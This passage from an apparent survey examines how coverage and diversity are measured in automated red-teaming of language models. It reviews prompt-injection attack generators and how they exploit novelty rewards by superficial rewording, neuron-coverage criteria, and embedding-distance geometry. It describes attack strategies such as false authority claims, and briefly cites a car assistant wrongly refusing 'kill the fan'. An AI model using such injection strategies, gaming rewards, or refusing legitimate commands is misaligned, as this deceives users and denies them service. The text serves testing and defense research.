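To measure variety, the researchers pooled the failures from all methods and grouped them by the embeddings of their prompts and responses. Coverage is the share of these groups that contain at least one of a method's failures. The table compares the original search, which has no novelty score, with the greedy diversified version and random testing. The failure figures are averages per run, calculated from the published results for each model.

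| System | Failures: original | Failures: diversified | Failures: random | Coverage: original | Coverage: diversified | Coverage: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models, unsafe requests | 207 | 120 | 77 | 50% | 58% | 65% |
| Navigation, open-source | 136 | 91 | 50 | 75% | 86% | 82% |
| Navigation, industrial | 196 | 147 | 125 | 94% | 99% | 94% |
| Car functions, open-source | 90 | 50 | 25 | 47% | 50% | 54% |

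On the fifth system, an industrial assistant for car functions, coverage was 95% or 96% for all three methods.

The diversified search found 25% to 44% fewer failures than the original on these four systems, but its coverage was 3 to 11 percentage points higher. The paper reports no significant difference in failures on the unsafe requests, which is hard to reconcile with averages of 207 and 120 failures. Over all five systems, adding the novelty score raised average coverage from 72% to 78%, the same as random testing. The diversified search still found more failures than random testing on the four systems in the table.

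These coverage figures measure variety per failure. For each configuration and run, the researchers sampled the same number of failures from every method, set by the method that found the fewest. This fairly compares how concentrated the failures are, but a tester keeps everything a search finds, and the original search's 207 failures may have reached as many groups in total as the diversified search's 120. The measurement also isn't fully independent of the search, because both use text embeddings.

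There can also be more groups than distinct problems. For one configuration of the industrial car assistant, a BMW expert reviewed the groups and merged related ones, leaving six types of failure. The most common was carrying out only part of a request. A rarer one was refusing a legitimate command, as when a user asked the assistant to "kill the fan" and it apparently took the slang as malicious.

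### How generators collect the bonus without new attacks

A trained generator has a stronger incentive to exploit a novelty term than an evolutionary search with fixed features, because it can change any part of the text. A study by He and colleagues examined two generators for prompt injection, RL-Hammer and PISmith. RL-Hammer's developers had tried rewarding low word overlap and large embedding distances, but found that the generator could satisfy these rewards by changing capitalization and wording, or by adding irrelevant text at the start, while keeping the same strategy.

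PISmith instead rewards randomness in the choice of tokens. It cuts this bonus to a small value when the average success in a group passes a threshold, so training encourages exploration less once the generator has found an attack that works.

One difficulty is that these measures compare whole prompts, so names, email addresses and account numbers can dominate the comparison. Two attacks may look different merely because they target different tasks. To compare strategies instead, He and colleagues use a language model to describe how each successful attack redirects the agent, without mentioning the specific task. For example, a description might be that the attack makes the user's task appear finished already.

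They then compress thousands of explanations into a small dictionary of basic strategies. If the columns of X are the embeddings of the explanations, they look for a dictionary D and a table of coefficients Γ that minimise

½ × ‖X − DΓ‖² + α × (sum of the absolute values in Γ).

The first term makes the combinations in DΓ match the explanations closely. The second makes most coefficients zero, so each explanation uses only a few basic strategies. An attack that combines two known strategies therefore doesn't count as a new one.

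For a new attack, the program finds the basic strategies that best match it, and a language model rates from 1 to 5 how completely those strategies explain it. The explainability score is this rating rescaled from 0 to 1. A rewording of a known attack should score close to 1, and an attack with an unfamiliar strategy should score close to 0.

This score tests for mode collapse. Every 25 training steps, He and colleagues built a dictionary from all the successful attacks so far and measured how well it explained attacks from ChatInject, a method that none of the generators had seen. If a generator keeps finding relevant new strategies, the score should rise. For RL-Hammer, it levelled off at about 0.20 against the small model Qwen3-4B and at 0.35 against Llama 3.1 8B. For PISmith, it stagnated or fell after the first two measurements, although the generator kept collecting successful attacks.

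### Paying only for new strategies that work

PIPETTE adds the following bonus to the ordinary reward for success:

coverage reward = success × (1 − explainability score),

where success is 1 or 0. A successful attack with an explainability score of 0.25 earns a bonus of 0.75. A successful rewording with a score of 1 earns no bonus, and neither does an attack that fails, however unusual it is. Multiplying by success removes the temptation in the opening example, where a large enough weight made failed but novel prompts the most profitable.

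A fixed dictionary would still let the generator find one new strategy and repeat it indefinitely. The program therefore rebuilds the dictionary at regular intervals, adding only attacks that the current version explains poorly. It also keeps the older strategies so that the generator can't earn the bonus for them again later.

He and colleagues next trained agents to resist the attacks each generator had collected, using either reinforcement learning or imitation of correct actions. They tested each trained agent against three unseen attack methods in 40 test cases. The table gives the success rate of whichever method worked best, so a lower rate means a better defense.

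| Source of training attacks | Attacks collected (Qwen, Llama) | Qwen, reinforcement | Qwen, imitation | Llama, reinforcement | Llama, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 4,282, 1,671 | 27.5% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| PISmith | 7,132, 1,783 | 47.5% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| PIPETTE | 8,299, 2,112 | 20.0% | 2.5% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith collected more attacks than RL-Hammer but produced a weaker defender in three of the four comparisons. One test case equals 2.5 percentage points, so most of these differences amount to one or two cases. Only the 20-point gap for Qwen with reinforcement learning is large. PIPETTE's attacks produced the strongest defender every time.

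PIPETTE also collected the most attacks, so the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. PISmith's results suggest that quantity alone is not enough. He et al. acknowledge that they have not shown that poor coverage alone caused the differences, or checked the language model's explainability ratings against human ones. If those ratings are systematically wrong, a generator could learn to exploit them too.

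### Naming the strategies in advance

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, object to measuring diversity by word frequency or sentence embeddings at all. Prompts can differ on both measures and still use the same style of attack to elicit the same kind of harm, and those are the differences a tester wants to know about. Their generator receives a risk category c and an attack style s and must write a prompt that fits both. Its reward is the average, over responses y, of

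P(category c given x and y) × P(style s given x) × unsafe score(x, y).

The two probabilities come from classifiers. If the response has an unsafe score of 0.9, and the probabilities are 0.8 for the category and 0.5 for the style, the reward is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. An effective attack in the wrong style therefore receives a low reward. Variety comes from choosing a different pair of category and style each time and from training several generators that specialise in different styles.

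This method's attacks covered 19.33% more pairs of category and style than those of the best earlier methods, by the paper's own measure. That measure favors the method, because the method's reward is built from the same kinds of labels. The reward also has no penalty for repetition, so a generator can get just as much reward by reusing one good prompt for each pair.

*AutoPI* takes the idea further by replacing the novelty reward with a published taxonomy of prompt injection, which has 34 techniques divided into 132 variants. For each test scenario, a language model writes one attack per variant and then reworks the failed ones with feedback from a judge. By default, *AutoPI* stops at the first success in each scenario.

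On the AgentDojo benchmark, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target, *AutoPI*'s successful attacks covered 31 of the 34 techniques. Three rival generators covered 21 or 22 each, and 28 combined. One of them, Climbing the Hill, uses reinforcement learning. With the same compute, it broke 84.1% of the scenarios, compared with 42.9% for *AutoPI*, but more than 99% of Climbing the Hill's successful attacks included a claim of authority.

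Since the same taxonomy guides *AutoPI* and defines the coverage score, the comparison favours it. To address this, the researchers used one procedure to label every successful attack from its text, regardless of the technique its generator had intended. They also compared 98 successful attacks from each generator. *AutoPI* still covered the most techniques, but its lead over the best rival, PIMiner, shrank to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. Finally, they measured variety by embedding distance, which doesn't depend on the taxonomy, and the results were mixed. Over all scenarios, PIMiner's attacks were as varied as *AutoPI*'s according to one embedding model and more varied according to another. On the scenarios that the benchmark's own fixed attack could not break, *AutoPI*'s attacks were more varied according to both models.

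The same program can also be used to maximize successful attacks instead of coverage. When it skipped the list and only refined the benchmark's fixed attack, it broke 67.0% of the scenarios with the same limit of 529 attempts, but the successful attacks covered only 20 techniques, and 99% of them kept a technique from the original. This strategy depends on having a strong attack to start from. On a second benchmark, where the borrowed starting attack broke none of the 41 scenarios, refining it broke 12, while working through the list broke 14. Testers with enough compute get the most by using both strategies. On AgentDojo, the two runs together broke 70.6% of the scenarios and covered 32 techniques, using 1.75 times as much compute as working through the list alone.

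## Coverage measured inside the model

Embeddings and category labels describe a prompt independently of the model under test, so two prompts that look alike may cause quite different activity inside that model. Neuron coverage, the family of criteria that began with *DeepXplore*, describes prompts by this activity. The tester runs the model on each prompt, records the numbers its layers compute, and scores how much of the possible activity the suite has produced.

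This activity may reveal differences that matter for safety. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, gave Llama 2 7B Chat four sets of 200 prompts: ordinary questions, paraphrases of those questions, harmful requests that the model refuses, and harmful requests with an attack attached. They grouped the prompts by the model's internal state. The refused requests and the attacks fell into one group early in the network but had separated by the end. The questions and their paraphrases stayed together throughout.

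### What the criteria count

A language model is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which combines information from different positions in the text, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. Every layer outputs a long list of numbers. Each place in the list is a neuron, and the number there is its activation. Suppose a layer has only four neurons, and three prompts produce these activations:

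| Prompt | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Paraphrase | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Attack | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The original criterion, here called threshold coverage, is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one prompt. With a threshold of 0.5, the question covers neuron A, so coverage is 25%. The paraphrase adds no neurons, and the attack adds C and D, which raises coverage to 75%. Typical activations vary so much between models that Zhou and colleagues used thresholds ranging from 0.1 to 50.

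Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that were among the k most active in their layer for at least one prompt. With k = 1, the three prompts in the example cover neurons A and D, or 50%. Top-k patterns are the distinct combinations of most active neurons that the prompts produce. The example has two. In a real model, a pattern lists the top neurons of every layer, so a change in one layer is enough to make a new pattern.

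Another criterion counts clusters of activations. Each prompt's activations at a given layer form a point, and a prompt starts a new cluster when its point is farther than a set limit from every existing cluster. The paraphrase is 0.2 from the question, and the attack is at least 0.94 from both, so a limit of 0.5 puts the question and paraphrase in one cluster and the attack in another.

Layer covariance, which Yuan, Pang and Wang proposed in 2023, needs no threshold. It measures how much the activations in a layer vary, separately and together:

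coverage of a layer = (1/m²) × sum over neurons i and j of |covariance of i and j|,

where m is the number of neurons and the sum includes each neuron paired with itself. The model's score is the sum over its layers. In the example, the score is 0.0025 for the first two prompts and 0.042 for all three.

Adding tests can lower this score, which is odd for a measure of coverage. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, give the example of a neuron that outputs 10 and −10 for two tests, so its variance is 100. Two more tests, with outputs of 5 and −5, reduce the variance to 62.5, although the suite still contains the first two. Yuan and colleagues therefore suggested ignoring any test that lowers the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. The final score is 62.5 if the tests with 5 and −5 come first and 100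 if they come last. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. The score also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to work out what share of the work remains.

### Criteria that cost too much

Many other neuron criteria require information that takes too much compute to collect for a language model. Section coverage divides the range of values each neuron took on the training data into equal sections and counts the sections a suite reaches. Boundary coverage counts the neurons a suite pushes outside that range. Finding these ranges requires running the model on its training data, which for Llama 3.1 is more than 15 trillion tokens.

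Surprise coverage compares each test's activations with those from the training data, so the tester must also run the model on that data and store the results. Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to store the internal states for only 8,000 queries. Criteria that trace paths or causal links between neurons come from work on small networks, and one of them took hundreds of times as long to compute as threshold coverage. Counting combinations of neurons is also hard, because a layer of 4,096 neurons has about 8.4 million pairs and 11 billion triples, and each triple has eight possible on-off states.

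Some of these criteria become feasible at a smaller scale. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) computed section and boundary coverage for models they had fine-tuned on narrow tasks, where the training sets are far smaller. They also computed a causal criterion, but only on three layers.

### Paraphrases and attacks

Zhou and colleagues tested the five criteria that need less computation on four open models: OPT-125M, Llama 2 7B Chat, Pythia 12B and Gemma 2 27B. They began with 1,500 ordinary queries and added either 500 paraphrases of those queries or 500 attacks. They think coverage under a good criterion should rise little for the paraphrases and a lot for the attacks. They also replaced 500 of the ordinary queries with attacks, so the suite stayed the same size. The table shows the average change in the attention layers, measured at the last token of each prompt.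 The last column is calculated from the results for each model.

| Criterion | 500 paraphrases added | 500 attacks added | 500 attacks replacing ordinary queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold coverage | +3.2% | +15.2% | +10.7% |
| Top-k neuron coverage | +7.5% | +17.4% | +5.6% |
| Top-k patterns | +33.0% | +33.0% | −0.3% |
| Activation clusters | +24.1% | +45.9% | +15.9% |
| Layer covariance | +2.8% | +44.0% | +41.0% |

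The number of top-k patterns rises by 33% in both cases because the suite grows by 33%, from 1,500 prompts to 2,000. In Llama 2's attention layers, each of the 1,500 ordinary queries produced a different pattern, even with k = 1. Almost every new prompt therefore adds a pattern, and the criterion measures little more than the number of prompts.

Top-k patterns are more informative in the feed-forward layers, mainly for Llama 2. There, the ordinary queries produced only 533 patterns. The paraphrases added 113 (21%) and the attacks added 483 (91%). In the other three models, the paraphrases raised the count by 29–33% and the attacks by 33–36%.

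Zhou and colleagues conclude that threshold coverage and top-k neuron coverage are the most dependable. Layer covariance separates attacks from paraphrases more sharply on average, but attacks increased it by anywhere from 5% for Llama 2 to 109% for OPT-125M. Results also depend on the layer. In the feed-forward layers, replacing 500 ordinary queries with 500 attacks lowered threshold coverage by 0.5% on average.

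It's also unclear which property of the attacks raised coverage. They came from a dataset that wraps harmful requests in templates, and look quite unlike everyday questions. Coverage rose even in the two models without safety training, which had little refusal behaviour to bypass. Zhou and colleagues suggest unusual templates and instructions as a possible reason. A comparison with harmless requests in equally strange templates would have been useful.

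### New inputs or new errors

Ren and colleagues tried to separate the effect of an error from the effect of unfamiliar text. They made small changes to the spelling or wording of 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly. The texts that the model still classified correctly formed a noisy set, and the ones it now got wrong formed an erroneous set. In a task where the model decided whether two questions meant the same thing, misspelling "How" as "Htow" didn't change the answer, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" did.

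Noisy and erroneous texts raised coverage by nearly the same amount. In decoder-only models such as Llama 2, noisy texts raised boundary coverage by 21.6 percentage points and erroneous texts by 22.1. Across all criteria and models, erroneous texts added only 0.32 points more than noisy ones according to the paper's summary, 0.28 according to its results section, and about 0.23 when calculated from its published table. Coverage therefore rose almost entirely because the texts were new.

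One exception to the average was threshold coverage in decoder-only models at the highest threshold, which rose by 1.9 points for noisy texts and 4.1 for erroneous ones. A higher threshold leaves more neurons uncovered by the original texts, so coverage has more room to rise. At the lowest threshold, the original texts already covered 100% of the neurons in BERT, an older language model, so the score could not increase.

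The criteria did better at measuring diversity. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with suites of slightly altered copies of a small sample of those texts. The originals should score highest, followed by a large suite of copies and then a smaller one. On the classification tasks, the scores followed this order in 26 of 33 configurations (a configuration is one model with one setting of a criterion). On translation and summarisation, they followed it in 18 of 22. Layer covariance accounted for many of the exceptions.

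Another test compared 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 split equally between two categories. Coverage scores rose in that order in 30 of 33 configurations. For Llama 2, doubling the number of texts within a category raised boundary coverage from 31.3% to 32.7%, while taking half of the 5,000 from a second category raised it to 45.0%. A tester could use such a score to notice that a suite is narrow, although counting the categories would be simpler if they are labelled.

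### Using coverage to guide a search

A criterion that barely distinguishes errors from noise might still help a search find errors, because it steers the search toward inputs unlike those already tried. Ren and colleagues started with 1,000 texts and produced 10,000 altered versions by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. Their guided search returned a version to the queue for further changes if it raised coverage without causing an error.

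| Search | Erroneous texts per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 |
| Guided by threshold coverage | 1,604 |
| Guided by upper boundary coverage | 1,801 |
| Guided by boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 |

Upper boundary coverage counts only activations above the training range. Combining the three criteria raised the error rate from 15.89% to 20.45%, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. The paper's table supports this figure, but its introduction gives the gain as 3.35%. Threshold coverage alone found only 15 more errors than random changes did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

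The guidance may not explain all of the larger gain. Ren and colleagues describe a random method that altered the original texts and a guided search that could alter texts it had already altered. Repeated changes take a text further from the original and are more likely to change the model's answer, whichever texts the search keeps. Using three criteria also keeps more texts for another round, because a rise in any one of them is enough.

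A fairer baseline would keep altered texts at random, and *LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) included one. Its nine criteria track the model both while it reads the prompt and while it writes its response. Three of them count neurons: those that exceed a threshold at any step, those that exceed it at more than a set number of steps, and those that rank in the top k of their layer at any step. Four use the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of the output of each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer). Each divides the range of one statistic into sections and counts the sections reached. The last two do the same for the model's uncertainty about the next token and for the probability it gives to its output.

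Xie and colleagues used these criteria to search for false answers to factual questions and for toxic continuations of a text. They compared the guided searches with random selection and two versions of AutoDAN, an attack method that evolves prompts over many generations. Averaged over four datasets, the guided searches succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 2 7B, compared with 57% for the baselines. On Vicuna, the rates were 49% and 43%. On one set of factual questions, the search that counted neurons above a threshold succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 70% for the better version of AutoDAN and 60% for random selection.

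These results are more favourable than those of Ren and colleagues, and the random baseline removes the objection about repeated changes. But the program altered prompts by deleting, inserting and swapping words, and a garbled question can produce a false answer without revealing much about the model. The success rate also doesn't show how many different weaknesses the search found. The criterion that most often performed best covered 91% of Llama 2 7B's neurons in a separate test with questions from a single category, so few uncovered neurons may have remained to guide the search.

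### Restricting coverage to safety-related activity

Most of a model's activity has little to do with safety, so a suite can raise neuron coverage by adding prompts on unrelated topics. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to measure only the safety-relevant activity. They run the model on a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly across a benchmark's categories, and record the activations in four middle layers. They then use principal component analysis to find the directions along which these activations vary most, and keep 64 per layer, far fewer than the thousands of neurons they started with.

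For a new prompt x, the activation along direction j is

f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ),

where h(x) is the list of activations in the layer, μ is its average over the calibration prompts, and v_j is an arrow of length 1 in direction j. Each prompt thus becomes a list of 64 numbers, f(x). The researchers also sort the calibration prompts into 32 clusters according to these numbers.

RACC's six criteria all have the form

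score = (number of items that at least one prompt covers) / (number of items),

and differ in the items and the covering rule. The table uses the paper's default settings.

| Criterion | Items | Prompt x covers an item if |
|---|---|---|
| Safety feature | 64 directions | f_j(x) > 5 |
| Top-k feature | 64 directions | f_j(x) is among the two strongest activations for x |
| Feature intensity | 640 bins, ten per direction | f_j(x) falls in the bin |
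| Semantic cluster | 32 clusters | the cluster's centre is the nearest to f(x) |
| Pairwise concept | 2,016 pairs of directions | f_i(x) > 2.5 and f_j(x) > 2.5 |
| Cluster boundary | 32 clusters | the cluster's centre is the nearest to f(x), but more than 8 away |

The pairwise criterion extends pairwise coverage from prompt features to directions that the program finds by itself. A prompt that exceeds 2.5 in 24 directions covers 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 pairs, or 14% of the total.

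Wei and colleagues tested the method on Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 with two benchmarks of harmful prompts, SorryBench and ORBench. They started with a plain suite from a benchmark and added the same number of prompts of various kinds. The table shows the average change in RACC's six criteria and in the five neuron criteria that Zhou and colleagues studied.

| Added prompts | SorryBench, RACC | SorryBench, neurons | ORBench, RACC | ORBench, neurons |
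|---|---|---|---|---|
| More from the benchmark | +5.82% | +8.75% | +11.02% | +7.90% |
| Paraphrases | +1.74% | +7.77% | +6.74% | +21.65% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.76% | +21.56% | +2.68% | +43.26% |
| Successful attacks | +7.67% | +9.60% | +17.89% | +12.89% |

Harmless prompts raised the average of the neuron criteria more than anything else, while RACC hardly changed. A tester who used this average to extend a suite of harmful prompts would therefore add harmless ones, such as cooking questions. The neuron criteria still respond correctly, because ordinary text causes activity that the harmful prompts have not produced. The average also combines very different measures. On SorryBench, threshold coverage started at 99% and rose by only 0.56% with the harmless prompts, while the number of top-k patterns rose by 41%.

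RACC scores also rose with the range of harms in a suite. Suites of 100 prompts scored 52% higher with ten categories of harm than with two, while the neuron average rose by 1%. Wei and colleagues used each method to rank batches of prompts from a pool in which half the prompts were paraphrases or harmless. On SorryBench, 70% of the prompts in the first half of the ranking were valid with RACC, and 25% with the neuron average. The neuron average did worse than a random order, which would give about 50%.

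### Problems with RACC's evidence

Some of RACC's results on attacks are uneven, which its average obscures. In Wei and colleagues' tables for Vicuna, successful attacks usually raised coverage by less than the same number of additional benchmark prompts. They tested each of the six criteria at three settings on both benchmarks. In these 36 comparisons, the attacks raised coverage by less in 29, by the same amount in three, and by more in four. These results contradict the paper's claim that successful attacks consistently raise coverage by substantially more, whatever the settings.

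The gain from attacks also varies between experiments. Four of the paper's experiments include the default settings for Vicuna on SorryBench. In these, attacks raised the average of the six criteria by 7.6%, 10.2%, 7.9% and 4.5%, while additional benchmark prompts raised it by 7.6%, 5.8%, 7.7% and 7.5%. The choice of prompts, or some other variation between runs, apparently affects the gain as much as whether the prompts succeed.

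The directions may not represent safety itself. The calibration set has no harmless prompts, so the analysis finds how harmful prompts differ from one another, which could include topic, length and phrasing. Wei and colleagues labelled five directions by reading the prompts with the highest values, and found themes such as deception, weapons and self-harm. But the prompt that added most to the pairwise criterion was a harmless-sounding question about how the model protects user data from hackers.

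Principal component analysis does not determine which end of a direction is positive, so a program could return either v_j or its opposite. The paper describes f_j as a magnitude, but the formula keeps the sign. If the program follows the formula, reversing v_j changes which prompts exceed the threshold, so the score depends on an arbitrary choice of sign.

Calibration and test prompts also came from the same benchmark, although no prompt was in both sets. To test the effect of this, Wei and colleagues calibrated RACC on two categories of harm at a time. Suites from two other categories scored 25% lower on average than suites from the calibrated pair, with the same number of prompts and categories. The researchers count this as a success because it shows that the score reflects the chosen concepts. But it also means a suite full of an unfamiliar kind of harm can score poorly even if it is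 a good suite, so RACC shares the main weakness of a fixed list of categories.

Measuring any of the neuron criteria requires access to the model's internal activations, which companies rarely give to outside testers. The experiments described here used open models with at most 27 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the largest systems.

### Should a suite that finds more failures score higher?

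Much of this evidence assumes that a good criterion gives failing tests a higher score. Zhou and colleagues require a criterion to be sensitive to attacks, and Wei and colleagues make this sensitivity a design principle. Ren and colleagues call neuron coverage largely a placebo for revealing errors because it lacks this sensitivity. Yuan and colleagues, who studied image classifiers, likewise expected a suite of images altered to fool the classifier to score higher than the ordinary test images.

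Kim and colleagues reject the assumption. In ordinary software, one test that exposes a fault usually covers much less of the program than a broad suite in which every test passes. A suite of only extreme cases might likewise expose many failures but leave most of the input space untested. They argue that a good suite needs typical inputs and borderline cases as well as attacks, and that coverage should reflect this breadth.

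On this view, the 0.32-point difference between errors and noise is not a defect, because statement coverage doesn't depend on whether a test passes either. A score that rises mainly for successful attacks would be closer to an attack detector. Zhou and colleagues built such a detector from the same kind of activations, and it distinguished attacks from ordinary queries with 93.61% accuracy. The detector can help block attacks, but testers can't use it to find which attacks are missing from a suite.

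Testers use coverage criteria because they hope the criteria will help them find failures. They can check this by building one suite with a criterion and another without it, then counting the distinct failures each exposes. The guided-search experiments come closest to this comparison, although the researchers counted failures without checking how many were distinct. Kim and colleagues criticise most of Yuan and colleagues' comparisons between suites, but accept that team's guided-search experiment as properly designed.

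Kim and colleagues also dispute the comparisons based on diversity. Yuan and colleagues assumed that 10,000 original images are more diverse than 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images, and Ren and colleagues' test with altered texts has the same design. People would agree, but the noise may make the network's activity differ greatly from copy to copy. If so, a high score for the copies accurately reflects what happens in the network. This objection weakens the result of 26 out of 33, but has less force against the 30 out of 33, where the categories came from the dataset's labels.

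The same question arises with paraphrases for language models. If a model refuses a request in one wording and complies in another, the second wording is a valuable test that a coverage criterion should not treat as redundant. Zhou and colleagues reduced the risk of this error by checking by hand that each paraphrase drew a response similar to the original's, but they paraphrased only ordinary questions.

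## Distance between texts in many dimensions

Farthest-point selection, neighbour graphs and many novelty rewards depend on distances between embeddings. The examples so far placed prompts on a line, but an embedding has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where distances behave differently.

Suppose a program draws two arrows of length 1 in independent random directions in 384 dimensions, the size of the small Sentence Transformers embeddings described earlier. If we rotate the space so that the first arrow lies along the first axis, the cosine similarity is the second arrow's first coordinate. The squares of that arrow's 384 coordinates add up to 1, and because its direction is random, each square has the same average, 1/384. The similarity therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation √(1/384), or about 0.05.

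About 95% of pairs of random unit vectors in 384 dimensions have a similarity between −0.1 and 0.1, or a Euclidean distance between 1.34 and 1.48. In three dimensions, the middle 95% of pairs range from 0.32 to 1.97. Among the roughly half a million pairs in a pool of 1,000 random vectors in 384 dimensions, the closest pair is about 1.24 apart and the farthest about 1.57. Making a suite larger barely reduces the distance to its nearest member. A typical vector is 1.33 from the nearest of 50 randomly chosen ones and 1.30 from the nearest of 500.

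The vectors for real prompts are not random. The two remarks about the weather had a similarity of 0.666, which is 13 standard deviations above zero. The effect must therefore be weaker for text, but how much weaker has to be measured.

### When the nearest neighbour is almost as far as the farthest

The general result comes from database research. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, considered a fixed number of data points and a query point, and let the number of dimensions m grow. Their condition is that, for some fixed power p above 0,

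variance of (distance^p) / (mean of distance^p)² → 0 as m grows.

If this holds, then for any ε > 0, the farthest point is at most 1 + ε times as far away as the nearest, with probability approaching 1.

Independent coordinates with the same distribution meet the condition. With p = 2, the squared distance is a sum of m independent terms, so its mean and variance both grow in proportion to m, and the variance divided by the squared mean shrinks like 1/m. Beyer and colleagues also give an example where the condition holds even though every dimension is correlated with every other. In their simulations with a million points in 20 dimensions, the farthest point was only four times as far away as the nearest.

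*Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) gives a similar example, with 10,000 random points in a 50-dimensional cube of side 1. The median distance to the nearest neighbour was 1.97, and the average distance between two points was 2.87. With the same number of points in a square of side 1, these distances would be about 0.005 and 0.52.

Distances remain useful in many dimensions in two cases. The first is when the data vary in only a few ways, because such data behave like low-dimensional data however many coordinates describe them. For example, distances between points on a plane kept their contrast in 100 dimensions. The second is when the data form tight clusters and the query falls inside one of them. If the query falls outside every cluster, the theorem applies to the choice of the nearest cluster. A new kind of attack may fall outside every existing cluster,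 and its nearest cluster may then mean very little.

*Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) notes that when distances are nearly equal, a little noise is likely to change which points are closest. But nearly equal distances do not necessarily make neighbours meaningless. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) separates data into a true signal and noise, and finds that neighbour relations can remain correct even when noise dominates the distances. A tester therefore needs both the distances and some outside knowledge of which prompts belong together.

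### How many prompts would cover the space

A volume argument gives a minimum size for any suite that is meant to cover a whole region rather than a pool. In d dimensions, shrinking a ball's radius by half divides its volume by 2^d. N balls of radius 0.5 therefore have at most N / 2^d times the volume of a ball of radius 1, so covering the larger ball takes

N ≥ 2^d.

Covering a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions takes at least (1/r)^d balls of radius r. For r = 0.5, this bound is 4 when d = 2, about a million when d = 20, and about 4 × 10^115 when d = 384. Increasing r to 0.9 still requires at least about 4 × 10^17 balls in 384 dimensions. Embeddings scaled to length 1 lie on the ball's surface, but covering the surface alone takes at least 2^d balls of radius 0.5.

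Equivalently, k prompts cannot cover the unit ball with a radius below k^(−1/d). For 1,000 prompts, the radius must be at least 0.03 in two dimensions, 0.71 in 20 and 0.98 in 384.

A few hundred prompts therefore leave a large gap somewhere in the embedding space. A suite can still cover a finite pool, since a suite that contains the whole pool has a covering radius of zero.

### Real text uses far fewer dimensions

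Texts vary in a limited number of ways, so their embeddings should lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the full embedding space, leaving most of that space empty. The number of dimensions of this surface is called the effective (or intrinsic) dimension.

One way to estimate the intrinsic dimension of a set of texts uses the distances from each text to its two nearest neighbours. If points are spread evenly over a d-dimensional surface, the second neighbour is more than t times as far away as the first for a share t^(−d) of points. For t = 1.5, that share is 44% in two dimensions and 0.03% in 20. The estimator finds the d that best fits the observed ratios of the two distances.

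Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, applied this method to 10,000 texts from Wikipedia. Some of the models take an instruction that specifies the embedding's purpose, and this instruction changed the result considerably. The last column, calculated from the volume argument, shows roughly how many times larger a suite must become to halve its covering radius.

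| Embedding model | Numbers per text | Purpose | Effective dimension | Growth needed to halve the radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte-Qwen2 | 3,584 | Clustering | 10.8 | 1,800 |
| SFR-2 | 4,096 | Clustering | 16.3 | 80,000 |
| gte-Qwen2 | 3,584 | Similarity | 38.5 | 4 × 10^11 |
| E5-small | 384 | Search queries | 41.6 | 3 × 10^12 |
| SFR-2 | 4,096 | Search queries | 81.4 | 3 × 10^24 |

The reply is correct, but 11 to 81 dimensions, though far fewer than 4,096, are still too many to make fine coverage of the whole region practical. The numbers are also rough. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) warns that estimates depend on the embedding model and that different estimators measure somewhat different things.

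Variations on a single text have a low effective dimension too. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) had language models write 3,000 variations of a medical text and embedded them in 768 dimensions. Estimates of the effective dimension ranged from 4 to 32 for one model and from 10 to 21 for another, depending on the temperature. A handful of paraphrases therefore cannot explore all the directions in which even one prompt can vary.

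Testers can roughly estimate the effective dimension of their own pool from the radii that farthest-point selection already produces. When Wilson increased the number of picks, k, from 1,000 to 5,000, the radius fell by 30% on data with 18 dimensions and by 14% on data with 100. If the radius is proportional to k^(−1/d), where d is the effective dimension, then d is about 5 for the first dataset and 11 for the second. Outliers can distort this estimate.

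All these measurements describe ordinary writing, but attackers can use any input the target model understands. Unusual input may work better if developers trained and tested the model's safeguards mainly on normal language. *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of prompt injection, includes encodings, transliteration and sequences with no ordinary meaning among its attack categories. An embedding model that has seen little of such text may place it almost anywhere. Low effective dimension in Wikipedia articles doesn't show how much these attacks can vary, and a pool that contains none of them can't be used to measure it.

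### Prompts that are close to everything

High-dimensional spaces also produce hubs, which are points among the nearest neighbours of very many others. If we list the five nearest neighbours of every prompt, each prompt appears in five lists on average. In high dimensions, a few prompts appear in far more lists and many appear in none.

*GICDM* (2026) measured this in image embeddings. In the least affected case, the most frequent 1% of images appeared in more than four times as many lists as average, and 10% of images appeared in none. The paper puts these figures at slightly over twice the average and under 1% when there are no hubs. It also found that hubness in random data increases with dimension.

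The cause is easiest to see in a pool whose members all lie at distance 1 from the centre, in random directions in 384 dimensions. Most pairs are about 1.41 apart. A prompt 0.9 from the centre is about 1.35 from a typical member, which is closer than about 97% of the pool is to that member. With δ = 1.36, this prompt is linked to two-thirds of the pool, while a prompt at distance 1 is linked to about 7%.

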